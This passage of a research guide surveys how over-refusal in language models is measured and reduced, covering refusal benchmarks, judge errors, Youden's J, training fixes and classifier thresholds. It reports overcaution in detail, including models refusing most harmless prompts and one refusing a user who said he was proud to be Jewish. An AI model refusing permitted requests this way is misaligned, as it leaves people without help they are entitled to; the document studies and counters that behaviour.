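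The two biology benchmarks also differ on what a model should refuse. One of Wintermute and colleagues' routine tasks is to design molecules that bind to a cobra toxin, which resembles work on antivenoms. Refusing it is too strict by the standards of scientific journals. Weidener and colleagues ask for a protein that binds to a staphylococcal toxin, in a prompt that mentions a research programme, and their main score counts a refusal as correct. A developer could defend either policy, but a model that treats such requests consistently cannot satisfy both benchmarks. Anyone using a public prompt set should therefore first compare its labels with their own policy, at least for a sample of the prompts.

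### Collecting the replies

As with exits, testers should use the product's own standing instructions and filters, because a refusal rate measured without the real instructions could be far off. Weidener and colleagues gave every model one neutral instruction to be a helpful research assistant, then tried four alternatives on five models with 36 of the prompts. Refusal rates varied by at most 6.7 percentage points for the two Claude models but by 27 to 87 points for the other three, mainly because one alternative told the model to refuse when in doubt.

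Models don't always give the same answer to the same prompt. Jordan sent every prompt once, then resent the refused ones four more times, except those that were clearly harmful. Depending on the model, between 9 and 144 prompts drew both refusals and other replies. Some testers avoid this variation by setting the model to always choose the most probable word, but that hides differences that users will encounter. Five runs per prompt, as in *RefusalBench*, are a reasonable compromise if the budget allows.

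The tester should also record whether the model refused or a filter blocked the request, since the two need different fixes. Wintermute and colleagues identify blocks from the standard messages and codes that each company's software returns. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model refused another 4%, which is about 7% of the tasks that reached it. Removing the filter would not necessarily reduce the total to 4%, because the model might refuse many of the tasks that the filter now blocks.

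The split between model refusals and filter blocks differs in other systems. A follow-up by LatchBio, one of the companies behind *BioSecBench-Refusal*, found that nearly all of Grok 4.6's refusals came from the model. In *RefusalBench*, every Claude refusal of the 15 openly harmful prompts was a filter block. Weidener and colleagues therefore treat their Claude results as a measurement of Anthropic's whole service, which may reveal little about the model itself.

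Fallback models also complicate measurement because the user gets an answer from a system other than the one under test. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how outside testers handled this for Claude Fable 5. Artificial Analysis, whose test tasks triggered a fallback about 8% of the time, counted the fallback's answers like any others. Vals AI published one set of scores that included the fallback's answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. When measuring over-refusal, it is best to count fallbacks as a separate category, because the same fallback may serve a student well but be useless to a researcher who is paying for the stronger model.

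Asking a model whether it would refuse a task is a poor substitute for giving it the task. Wintermute and colleagues also had agents judge whether each task was acceptable. In this version, GPT-5.5 turned down 20% of the routine tasks in one harness, compared with 4% when it just had to do them.

### Deciding what counts as a refusal

The simplest method is to search each reply for phrases such as "I cannot". It is fast and gives the same result every time, but it misses some refusals and counts some answers as refusals. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* points out that it depends on stock wording, which models without instruction training don't reliably use. The detector in *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) compares the beginning of a reply with standard refusals and ignores whatever follows, even a full answer. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) estimates how likely a model is to refuse using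 a phrase list that includes "No," and "It is not accurate". A helpful answer can also start with "No,", for example when someone asks whether it is dangerous to kill a frozen program.

A safety classifier can't replace phrase matching as a way to measure over-refusal. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) explains that such a classifier checks whether a reply is safe, and a needless refusal counts as safe. In the paper's tests on versions of Gemma, a classifier usually found less over-refusal than phrase matching did.

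Most recent studies use another language model as the judge, which works well for clear refusals. Al Hasan and Biswas had two models from different families judge the same replies. The correlation between the judges' results was 0.99 for over-refusal but only 0.36 for harmful compliance, because they treated disclaimers and indirect help differently. One judge found that Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers 0.11% of the time, and the other found 1.12%. Testers can therefore trust over-refusal rates more than harmful-compliance rates, which serve as the control for catching models that answer too much.

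Judges can also misclassify replies. In *RefusalBench*'s test of alternative instructions, one of the three judges marked 58% of the replies as non-responsive, compared with 10 to 17% for the other two. Weidener and colleagues noticed the problem when they read these replies, many of which were long and technical, and changed their definition of refusal for that test. A tester who used only that judge might have concluded that the models had stopped working.

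Judging errors matter most when refusals are rare. Suppose that a judge wrongly marks a share *a* of helpful replies as refusals and misses a share *b* of real refusals. If it reports a refusal rate *m*, the true rate is

(m − a) / (1 − a − b).

With *m* at 2%, *a* at 1% and *b* at 5%, the true rate is about 1.1%, so nearly half of the reported over-refusal comes from the judge's errors. Recent models' scores on XSTest are in this range. To estimate *a* and *b*, people have to label a sample of replies, including many that the judge classified as helpful.

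Partial help is the hardest case to classify. Suppose a trainer asks for a sample phishing email to show to new staff, and the model lists the warning signs of phishing but doesn't write the email. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) follows OR-Bench in treating such a reply as an indirect refusal, and counts it with the outright ones. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a five-point scale, and would probably score this reply 2, for a soft or partial refusal. The worst score, 5, is for a model that lectures the user, refuses even safe related requests or ends the conversation. The scale is more informative, but two studies can still report very different rates for the same replies if they use different thresholds for what counts as a refusal.

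The definition of refusal can vary even within one paper. *RefusalBench* defines its headline measure as direct refusals plus non-responsive replies in its methods section, but uses direct plus indirect refusals in its results. On dual-use prompts, GPT-5.4 Mini's rate is 42.1% by the second definition and would be 31.0% by the first. Gemini 3.1 Pro's is 17.0% and would be 9.0%. Neither definition includes Gemini's most common response to these prompts, which was to help with part of the task and withhold the rest (64% of the time). These replies are safety failures if they supplied the dangerous part and close to ideal if they left out only that part, but a refusal rate doesn't show which happened.

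Zhang and colleagues address this by also measuring safe completion, meaning a reply that acknowledges the risks and still gives substantial, accurate information. This is a sensible goal for a question about combining medicines. But a correct answer to a harmless question does not count as safe completion if it has no warning, so a developer who optimized only for this score might add needless warnings to harmless answers.

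A judge has to decide whether an agent had a good reason to stop. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) first checks the agent's actions against written policies and permissions, and uses a model only for cases that these can't settle. The model labels each of those cases as over-refusal, justified refusal or no refusal. Written permissions make judging much easier, because the judge doesn't have to guess whether the agent should have sent a file, for example.

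### A score that blanket refusal can't win

Once testers have a refusal rate for each group of prompts, they can combine the two rates into Youden's J:

J = share of harmful prompts refused − share of harmless prompts refused.

A perfect model scores 1. A model that refuses everything scores 1 − 1 = 0, and a model that answers everything scores 0 − 0 = 0. A model that refuses at random also scores about 0. A negative score means the model refuses harmless prompts more often than harmful ones.

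A hypothetical model that refuses 95% of harmful prompts and 60% of harmless ones has a J of 0.35. A second that refuses 80% of harmful prompts and 2% of harmless ones has a J of 0.78. The first looks safer if we count only refusals of harmful prompts, but it refuses so many harmless ones that its refusals are much weaker evidence that a request is harmful.

*RefusalBench* found the same kind of reversal among real models. Across all 141 prompts, refusal rates ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6. This table gives results for seven of the 19 models. The first J treats dual-use prompts as harmful, and the second uses the 15 openly harmful prompts instead.

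| Model | All 141 prompts refused | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | Openly harmful refused | J, dual-use | J, openly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 100% | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 100% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% | 0.79 | 0.97 |
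| GPT-5.4 Mini | 20.7% | 4.3% | 42.1% | 10.7% | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% | 0.13 | 0.92 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.3% | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Kimi K2.6 refused the most prompts, but at nearly the same rate in each group. Grok 4.20 ranked seventh by refusal rate and first by J, whichever harmful prompts we use. Claude Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt, so the stricter Opus 4.7 could only have a lower J.

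Gemini 3.1 Pro scores poorly if models should refuse dual-use research requests, but it is one of the best models in the study if they should help. Weidener and colleagues prefer the J that counts refusal as correct because they consider it the harder and more relevant test. But their dual-use prompts describe legitimate research, and a laboratory working on vaccines or antitoxins would have good reason to prefer the J that counts helping as correct.

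GPT-5.4 Mini appears to refuse dual-use research more often than openly harmful requests, which would be strange. This may be partly because the two sets of replies were judged differently. Weidener and colleagues used three judge models for the main prompts, but searched for refusal phrases in the replies to the openly harmful ones. In a check on 150 replies, the two methods agreed on 97.3%, and all four disagreements were hedged refusals that the phrase search had missed. GPT-5.4 Mini refused indirectly more often than any other model, so the phrase search may have missed more of its refusals.

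Small differences in J often can't be distinguished from chance. If a test has *n* harmful and *k* harmless prompts, and the model refuses a share *h* of the harmful ones and *f* of the harmless ones, the standard error of J is about √(h(1 − h)/n + f(1 − f)/k). With 47 prompts in each group, as in *RefusalBench*, the second invented model's score of 0.78 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.66 to 0.90. Repeating each prompt five times narrows this interval only a little. Grok's lead of 0.11 over the next model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, could therefore be partly luck, but its lead of 0.75 over Kimi K2.6 is too large for luck to explain.

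J also gives the same weight to both kinds of error. A third invented model that refuses 98% of harmful prompts and 20% of harmless ones has the same J as the second, 0.78. But the second model lets through ten times as many harmful prompts, and the third refuses ten times as many harmless ones. The third is probably better for a tool that can help design viruses, and the second for a homework helper. A developer can make this choice explicit by deciding how many percentage points of over-refusal are as bad as one point of missed harmful prompts, then adding up the errors with that weight.

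J also doesn't depend on how common harmful requests are. If they are rare enough, nearly every refusal can be a mistake even when J is 0.78. The same can happen with exits meant for rare abusive chats.

As with exits, an average can hide groups of users that a model treats much worse than others. The four Claude models in *RefusalBench* refused 10% of benign requests to predict a protein's structure but every benign request to make a protein more stable. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama 3.1 8B refused 16% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people, about twice its overall rate on the same test set. In one case, the closely related Llama 3 8B refused to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish. Testers should therefore break down both refusal rates by subject and user group, and use J mainly as a quick check for blanket refusal.

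### Over-refusal in system cards

Developers publish their own over-refusal results in system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests at release. In its card for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic reports very low rates of over-refusal on topics related to its usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias. In the card for Claude Opus 5, it reports that the model's over-refusal rate on benign requests is among the lowest of any recent model. On cybersecurity tasks in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

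Jordan's results for Opus 5 seem quite different from Anthropic's. On OR-Bench's hard prompts, a filter blocked 17.4% of requests, and the model refused another 6.2%. Both can be accurate, because OR-Bench's hard prompts were chosen to be difficult, whereas Anthropic's tests may be closer to what people normally ask. Also, about three quarters of the stops Jordan recorded came from the filter, and a test of the model alone would miss those.

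Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. In their September 2026 card, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1, the version with looser safeguards, rarely over-refused benign requests on sensitive topics. Anthropic also warns that Fable 5.1's classifiers will keep blocking some benign uses, because the company chose a wider safety margin for cybersecurity. Most people can use only Fable 5.1, so the low over-refusal rate was measured on a version they don't have access to.

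Comparing companies is harder still, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have different policies on what to refuse and their models decline in different ways. OpenAI has trained models to answer dual-use questions with safe, general guidance, as Zhang and colleagues describe, and such a model will seem to refuse far less if the judge counts only outright refusals. A card can also go out of date without any change to the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro's new biology filters, for example, made earlier results out of date. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an outside test of Fable 5's classifier on exam questions, warns about this.

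To compare models from different companies, a buyer will have to run the same prompts on all of them at about the same time, with the same judge. Keeping the full replies as well as the scores is also worthwhile. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench*, a collection of results for 26 models, scores replies by phrase matching but keeps their full text, so anyone who distrusts the scores can grade the replies again.

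## Training a model to refuse more accurately

A developer whose tests reveal over-refusal can retrain the model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones more accurately. Simply making it refuse less would let through more harmful requests. This is still difficult. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) presents an open-weight model that refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests but answers only 81.5% of harmless ones.

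### What a model learns from refusals

Developers usually teach a model to refuse by training it on harmful requests paired with replies that decline them. These examples don't show which part of a request made it harmful. If nearly every training request containing "kill" or "poison" is paired with a refusal, the model can learn to predict a refusal from the word alone, and may then refuse a question about how to kill a frozen program.

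Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, traced part of over-refusal to the wording of the refusals used in training. They took models that had not yet learned to follow instructions and trained them on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests, varying only the replies to the harmful requests. An ordinary refusal has a stock opening, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", followed by an explanation. After training on replies like this, Llama 3.1 8B refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. A version trained on the explanations alone answered the balloon question but still refused to help with blowing up a house.

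| Replies to harmful requests in training | Harmless XSTest prompts answered | Harmful prompts answered (AdvBench) | Harmful prompts answered (MaliciousInstruct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock opening and explanation | 39% | 2% | 2% |
| Stock opening only | 48% | 3% | 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!" and explanation | 44% | 2% | 4% |
| Opening in 15 different wordings, and explanation | 55% | 2% | 2% |
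| Explanation only | 71% | 2% | 6% |
| Explanation that names the requested action | 80% | 4% | 5% |

Starting the safety replies with "Thank you for asking!", a phrase unrelated to safety, brought back most of the over-refusal, so the repetition seems to matter more than the apology. A model writes one word at a time, and if its safety replies all begin alike, that opening can commit it to a safety reply before it writes anything about the request. Explaining the specific danger makes the model use more of what the user wrote.

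Kim and Kim also tested individual words. They gave the stock opening only to harmful training requests that contained one chosen word, such as "shoot", and used plain explanations for the rest. The model then answered 72% of harmless prompts about shooting (photographs, for instance), down from 88%. They repeated this with "drug", "kill", "money" and "steal". For each word, the version trained with the stock opening on that word answered fewer harmless prompts containing it than any other version did, although for "kill" the drop was only three prompts out of 50.

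Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, found that models learn to refuse in response to the harmless parts of harmful requests, as well as to alarming words. If a training request asks for help with a fake testimonial video, the model may learn to associate refusal with "create a video", or even with "can you help me". To test this, they had GPT-4o remove the harm from the training requests while keeping the rest. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet became one about opening it legally. A version of Llama 3 refused 3.6% of these rewritten requests before safety training and 71% afterwards, even though the training gave harmless examples four times as much weight as harmful ones. When GPT-4o rewrote the requests more loosely, making them less like the originals, the trained model refused 45%.

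### Why training favours refusal

Even a model that judged every request well would refuse many harmless ones if its training punished harmful answers much more than needless refusals. Suppose that a harmful answer costs the model H points, a needless refusal costs R, and the request has a probability p of being harmful. Answering costs pH on average and refusing costs (1 − p)R, so the model does better by refusing whenever

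p > R / (H + R).

If H is 19 times R, the model should refuse any request with more than a 5% chance of being harmful, and most of its refusals near that threshold will be mistakes. If R is zero, it should refuse any request that might be harmful.

R can be close to zero in practice even if nobody chose that value. The training scheme in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* rewards helpfulness on ordinary instruction-following tasks and safety on harmful requests. Training on only these would rarely penalize a model for refusing a harmless question that sounds dangerous, because the training data would contain few such questions.

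Making the two penalties equal can cause a different problem, in which the model swings between over-refusal and unsafe answers. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) reports this from early experiments with roughly equal weights, on a system for requests that combine pictures and text. The researchers then gave safety a much larger weight and kept a smaller penalty for over-refusal. They give no figures for the early experiments, and other systems may behave differently.

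In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic also writes that failing to help has a downside in most cases, though one that is sometimes worth accepting. In the terms used above, R is usually above zero but may be smaller than H. Anthropic doesn't give a ratio, and for most requests it doesn't want a fixed rule. It hopes Claude will understand the considerations well enough to work out any such rule for itself, and to act well where a rule would fail. A few prohibitions, such as the one on giving significant help to a bioweapons attack, apply without this weighing. The constitution sets out these aims but doesn't provide evidence that training achieves them.

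### One direction or many

A model's activations can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In the influential paper *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Andy Arditi and colleagues found that in each chat model they studied, one direction in this space largely controlled whether the model refused. Pushing the activations in that direction made the models refuse harmless instructions.

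Later work has complicated this account. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarizes two of the main revisions. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each produce refusal. Zhao and colleagues found separate signals for whether a request is harmful and whether the model will refuse it. If those signals can differ, a model might refuse a request that its internal signal marks as harmless, and better recognition of harm would not fix that. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) lists other researchers who describe refusal as conditional or as involving more than one direction.

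Joad and colleagues compared the directions for 11 kinds of refusal using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Most pairs scored between 0.4 and 0.6. But strengthening any of the 11 had much the same effect on how often the model refused. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused, for example by citing a policy or by asking for missing information. Joad and colleagues suggest that the different kinds of refusal share a core of internal features and that each adds some of its own.

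A control this coarse is bound to block harmless requests. If every request had a refusal score and the model refused anything above 10, it would answer both a harmful request that scored 9 and a harmless one that scored 8.5. Adding 2 to every score would make it refuse both.

*OPIUM* (2026) reports almost exactly this result for Qwen2.5 7B. Pushing the model towards refusal cut its harmful answers from 32.5% to 14.1%, but full answers to harmless prompts also fell, from 56.3% to 38.4%. If we count anything short of a full answer as a refusal, Youden's J stayed at 0.24, so the model became stricter without getting better at recognizing harm. An adjustment optimized for both refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones did better, with 27.5% harmful answers and 61.3% full answers to harmless prompts, although it lost most of the safety gain. On Llama 3.1 8B, this adjustment was barely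 better than simply pushing the model towards refusal.

### Adding matched harmless examples

The most direct way to reduce over-refusal is to train the model on harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones, paired with helpful answers. The words or subject that both kinds of request share then no longer predict a refusal.

In *FalseReject*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a training set of about 15,000 such requests, along with the test set that Jordan used. One model wrote requests that sounded dangerous, and another judged whether they really were. The researchers kept a request only if at least one model from a separate pool refused it and a final check found it harmless. The training responses acknowledge that the request could have a safe or an unsafe meaning, answer the safe one in detail, and explain any concerns about the unsafe one.

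The researchers then trained five small models on 12,000 general examples and 1,300 from FalseReject, and compared them with models trained on general examples alone. Llama 3 8B's success rate rose from 57% to 99% on the FalseReject test, and from 45% to 65% on OR-Bench's hard prompts, which came from a different source. The benefit on these unfamiliar prompts was about half as large, and the model still refused about a third of them. Harmful compliance didn't rise on any of the four safety tests.

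The scoring is more lenient than it looks, because a partial answer that avoids harmful content counts as a success on both harmful and harmless prompts. A model that gave only cautious partial answers would score 100% on both, and the training answers could push a model in that direction because they discuss unsafe meanings. Anyone who repeats the experiment should count full answers separately.

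Xue and colleagues needed far fewer examples. They started with a version of Llama 3 that refused very little, then trained one model on their 248 rewritten harmless requests and another on about 22,000 general examples from Alpaca, a public dataset. Both models also trained on the same harmful requests.

| | Before safety training | With general examples | With matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
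| Ordinary conversation refused (Koala) | 5% | 57% | 21% |
| School maths problems refused (GSM8K) | 0% | 96% | 1% |
| OR-Bench hard prompts refused | 17% | 100% | 59% |
| Harmful prompts answered (SORRY-Bench) | 86% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

The general examples produced a model that refused nearly all school maths problems. The matched examples almost eliminated those refusals, even though the problems look nothing like requests to break into filing cabinets. But harmful answers rose from 1.4% to 8.0%, and when Xue and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores on its own replies, they rose from 8% to 25%. The researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases, so some replies counted as answers may have been refusals in unusual words.

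Matched examples also help when a developer adds a new kind of refusal. Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, trained a model to decline questions about events after its training data ended. The model also began refusing about 15% of ordinary trivia questions, up from almost none. This stopped when they added one answerable question about a dated event for every refusal example.

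### Reasoning about a written policy

A model trained only on examples has to infer the policy behind them. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to teach the policy directly. OpenAI gives a model a request and the relevant safety rules, and has it reason about the rules before answering. It then removes the rules from the prompt and trains the model on the reasoning and the answer, so that it learns to recall the rules without being shown them. In a final stage, the model answers more requests and is trained on scores from a judge that can see the policy.

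OpenAI reports that o1, an early model trained this way, was better than GPT-4o both at resisting attempts to get around its rules and at answering XSTest's harmless prompts. It also reports strong results on situations unlike those in training. But XSTest is easy for recent models. When Zhang and colleagues ran 29 models on FalseReject, a harder test, o1 gave full answers far less often than the average model that doesn't reason first. DeepSeek-R1, which also reasons first, had the highest rate of full answers, at 87.5%, so reasoning alone doesn't determine how much a model over-refuses.

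One possible explanation is that a model can reason without weighing the question. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* calls such reasoning a "rubber stamp" for a decision the model has already made. The researchers gave 1,000 harmful requests to four open models. The models' reasoning rarely explored a harmful reading of the request, and when it did, the answers tended to be harmful too. This is only indirect evidence about over-refusal, because none of the requests was ambiguous.

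The researchers then trained a small model with separate rewards for its reasoning and its answer. They encouraged the model to explore harmful interpretations in its reasoning but required its answer to be safe, hoping it would get better at recognizing when a request had a harmless meaning. It scored 0.930 on a combined measure of safety and helpfulness, compared with 0.892 for a model rewarded only for its final answer. Most of the harmless training tasks were unlike the borderline prompts in the test, so the improvement probably didn't come from familiarity with such prompts.

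However, the combined measure is poor. It is the quadratic mean of two rates, √((s² + c²)/2), where s is the share of attacks the model resists and c is the share of harmless prompts it answers. A model that refused everything would score 0.71, while one that resisted 80% of attacks and answered 80% of harmless prompts would score only 0.80, so a builder needs to see the two rates separately. The method also produces harmful text in the reasoning, so a product that displays reasoning to users would have to hide it.

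The content of the policy also affects how a model refuses. A model that reasons carefully about a list of prohibitions will find many reasons to refuse and few to help. Anthropic's passage on the downsides of unhelpfulness gives Claude reasons to weigh against refusing, but Anthropic has not published a comparison that isolates the passage's effect.

### A threshold that can move after training

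With all these methods, a developer has to retrain the model to make it stricter or more lenient. Jain and colleagues avoid this by putting a marker at the start of every training reply, one for refusals and another for answers. When the trained model receives a request, it assigns a probability to the refusal marker. If that probability exceeds a threshold, the software inserts the marker, and the model then usually writes a refusal. The developer can lower the threshold to get more refusals or raise it to get fewer.

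The markers helped even before anyone adjusted the threshold. On CoCoNot, a version of Llama 3 8B trained with them refused more of the requests it should refuse, in all five categories, than a version trained without them. It also refused fewer of the similar requests it should answer (13.3% compared with 18.2%). Jain and colleagues suspect that how much the markers help depends on the model and the training settings.

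A single threshold has the same weakness as a single direction. Setting T to 0.1 raised safety refusals from 99.5% to 100%, but it also raised refusals of requests the model should answer from 13.3% to 22.8%. Separate markers for the five categories gave finer control. Jain and colleagues lowered the threshold only for requests that treat the model as human and for questions with no single answer. Correct refusals rose from 85% to 90% in the first category and from 86% to 94% in the second, while mistaken refusals rose only from 11.6% to 11.9%. They chose these thresholds on the same questions they used to report the results, so the gain on new questions will probably be somewhat smaller.

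Changing the threshold also can't undo refusals that the model learned from other training data. In the experiment with questions about dates, mistaken refusals never fell below about 35% at any threshold, because the model had also learned to refuse from its general training data. The markers are not fully reliable either. On CoCoNot, the model refused in 46 of the 323 cases where it had produced the marker for an answer.

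### Rewarding the most helpful safe answer

The methods so far treat refusal as a yes-or-no decision about the request. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue that this works badly for dual-use requests. They worded the same technical question about setting off pyrotechnics in two ways, and OpenAI's o3 answered one version in full and refused the other.

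OpenAI's alternative, which it used for GPT-5, is to judge the reply. One judge gives each reply a safety score s between 0 and 1, and another gives it a helpfulness score h between 0 and 1. The reward is

r = h × s.

Suppose someone asks about a dangerous chemical. Full instructions for misusing it might score 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, so the reward is 0. A bare refusal is safe but nearly useless, so its reward might be 0.1. A general explanation with advice on safe handling might get 0.6. Training that rewarded only correct refusals would not push the model toward the explanation. A refusal can also score well for helpfulness if it gives reasons and suggests alternatives.

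OpenAI changed its policy at the same time. Previously, the model was supposed to refuse anything that too closely resembled a request for advice on wrongdoing. It is now supposed to consider whether its reply would make harm materially easier, so it may describe common methods of car theft in general terms. It should still refuse if a user states a clear intention to do harm.

Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 sensitive prompts from ChatGPT users. The new training made replies to dual-use prompts safer and didn't much change the safety of replies to harmless or malicious ones. Human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of the new model's replies safe, against 87% for the model trained to refuse. They found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model more helpful in 30%.

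On a scale from 1 to 4, helpfulness rose by more than a point for malicious prompts, where the model now offered warnings or alternatives instead of a bare refusal. The gains for harmless and dual-use prompts were small, so much of the improvement had little to do with over-refusal. Yuan and colleagues also scored helpfulness only on safe replies, so the two models' averages don't cover exactly the same cases.

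Harmful compliance rose slightly in one area, malicious requests about illegal activity. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably less serious, because the new model's unsafe replies generally contained less dangerous detail. On prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's, though the two models differ in many other ways.

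Prompts from ChatGPT are realistic but probably similar to the ones OpenAI trained on. GPT-5 still refused about two thirds of the hard prompts in *Health-ORSC-Bench*. That set exaggerates the problem, but the result shows that safe completions have not solved it. Safe completions can also give legitimate users less information than they got before. GPT-5 withheld the technical details when asked the neutrally worded pyrotechnics question that o3 had answered, and a licensed display engineer might well call that over-refusal.

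*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research on replacing bare refusals with explanations and safer alternatives. Its own method keeps the refusal but makes the rest of the reply more useful.

### Choosing a method

A builder who can't retrain the model can put better examples in its prompt. Kim and Kim gave the untrained Llama 3.1 8B a prompt with five sample exchanges, two of them about safety. When the safety examples contained explanations without a stock opening, the model answered 81% of XSTest's harmless prompts instead of 52%, and harmful answers rose from 3–4% to 6%. The effect may be smaller on a commercial model that has already had safety training.

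Matched examples are the best place to start for anyone who can train the model, because a few hundred can make a large difference. The builder can collect real cases of over-refusal, look for the harmful training requests they resemble, and write harmless counterparts to those requests. It is also worth removing the stock openings from the training refusals and having each one explain what makes the request dangerous.

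Whether the extra harmful answers are acceptable depends on the product. If 1% of requests were harmful, and Xue and colleagues' rates for ordinary conversation and SORRY-Bench held in use, the matched examples would prevent about 3,600 needless refusals in every 10,000 requests and let through about 7 more harmful answers. They would be worth using unless a harmful answer did more than about 500 times as much damage as a needless refusal. They are an easy choice for a homework helper, but could well be the wrong choice for a tool that can help design viruses.

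Refusal markers suit a company whose customers need different policies, such as the operator of a general chatbot and a shop that sells firearm-cleaning equipment. Safe completions are better for dual-use subjects in which a general answer is useful and only the details are dangerous. They depend on a judge that can recognize those details, which may require specialists in the field. Policy reasoning takes time and computing power before the model replies, so it makes most sense when the rules are complicated and depend on context. A developer can also combine methods, as OpenAI did when it built safe completions on top of policy reasoning.

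Whichever method the builder chooses, the final test should include at least one subject missing from the new training examples. If over-refusal decreases only on subjects in those examples, the model has probably learned a list of exceptions. The builder should also rerun the harmful prompts after every round of training, and count full answers, partial answers and refusals separately. None of these methods stopped every harmful answer in testing, so if a single harmful answer could be catastrophic, the model also needs a separate safety classifier.

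## Setting the threshold of a safety classifier

A safety classifier gives each request or reply a score, and the software blocks whatever scores above a threshold. A developer can move the threshold without retraining anything, which makes it a quick way to make a product stricter or more lenient. But a lower threshold blocks more harmless requests as well as more harmful ones, so the developer has to decide how many mistaken blocks to accept.

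### The cost rule

The rule for penalties in training also applies to a classifier, except that here the developer can set the threshold directly. Let C_false be the cost of a false positive, C_miss the cost of a false negative, and p the probability that a particular request is harmful. Blocking the request is cheaper on average when

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If a miss and a false positive are equally bad, the classifier should block anything that is more likely to be harmful than not. If a miss is 999 times as bad as a false positive, it should block anything with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful.

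For the worst harms, the threshold can be far lower. Suppose that one harmful biology answer in 10,000 contributed to an attack that did $10 billion of damage. The average miss would then cost $1 million. If a false positive wasted $5 worth of somebody's time, the classifier should block any request with more than about a 1 in 200,000 chance of being harmful. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones to within a factor of ten. But a developer who takes such attacks seriously can reasonably block questions that are almost certainly innocent.

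How much harm each kind of error does also depends on the rest of the system. If blocked requests go to a fallback model that answers nearly as well, a false positive does less harm, so the rule gives a lower threshold. If a false positive does a tenth as much harm, a threshold of 0.1% falls to about 0.01%. The classifier then produces more false positives, so users may not notice much improvement even though each one does less harm.

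When a classifier misses a harmful request, the miss adds harm only to the extent that the answer lets the user do more than they already could. Developers call this added capability "uplift". If a search engine or a weaker model would have given the same information, blocking the request prevents very little harm.

Applying the rule takes some care, because a classifier's score usually isn't the probability that a request is harmful. Suppose half of the classifier's training examples were harmful, but only 1 in 10,000 real requests is. A score of 0.99 then means the request's features are 99 times as common among harmful requests as among harmless ones. Since harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by 9,999 to 1, the real probability of harm is only about 1%. With a threshold of 0.99, far fewer than 99% of blocks would be correct.

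A developer can also start from how many refusals users will tolerate. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, set each classifier's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chat logs, and then compared how well the classifiers withstood attacks. Using the same refusal rate makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't show whether 0.1% is the right rate for a product.

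### When nearly every block is a mistake

If 100 out of a million requests are harmful, a classifier that catches 99% of them and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the harmless ones will block 99 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones. Fewer than 2% of its blocks are correct, even though its Youden's J is 0.985, close to the maximum of 1.

This may still be the right setting. Compared with having no classifier, it prevents 99 harmful answers at a cost of about 50 mistaken blocks each, which is a bargain if the harmful answers would help someone build a weapon. But the developer also has to compare the setting with other possible settings of the same classifier. Here are three invented ones:

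| Threshold | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocks that are correct | Extra mistaken blocks per extra catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 90 | 200 | 31% | – |
| Medium | 97 | 1,000 | 9% | 114 |
| Low | 99 | 5,000 | 2% | 2,000 |

Moving from the medium threshold to the low one catches two more harmful requests and blocks 4,000 more harmless ones. The low threshold is therefore worth choosing only if missing a harmful request does more than 2,000 times as much harm as blocking a harmless one. That could easily be true for nerve agents, but it isn't for swearing, where even the high threshold might annoy more people than it protects.

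The last column is more useful than the share of correct blocks because it describes the requests that the decision affects. It is also harder to measure, because there are only two extra catches in a million requests. A tester would need a very large sample of real traffic, or a separate set of harmful test requests that may not resemble what attackers send.

Reducing both kinds of error takes a better classifier.

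### How low refusal rates can go

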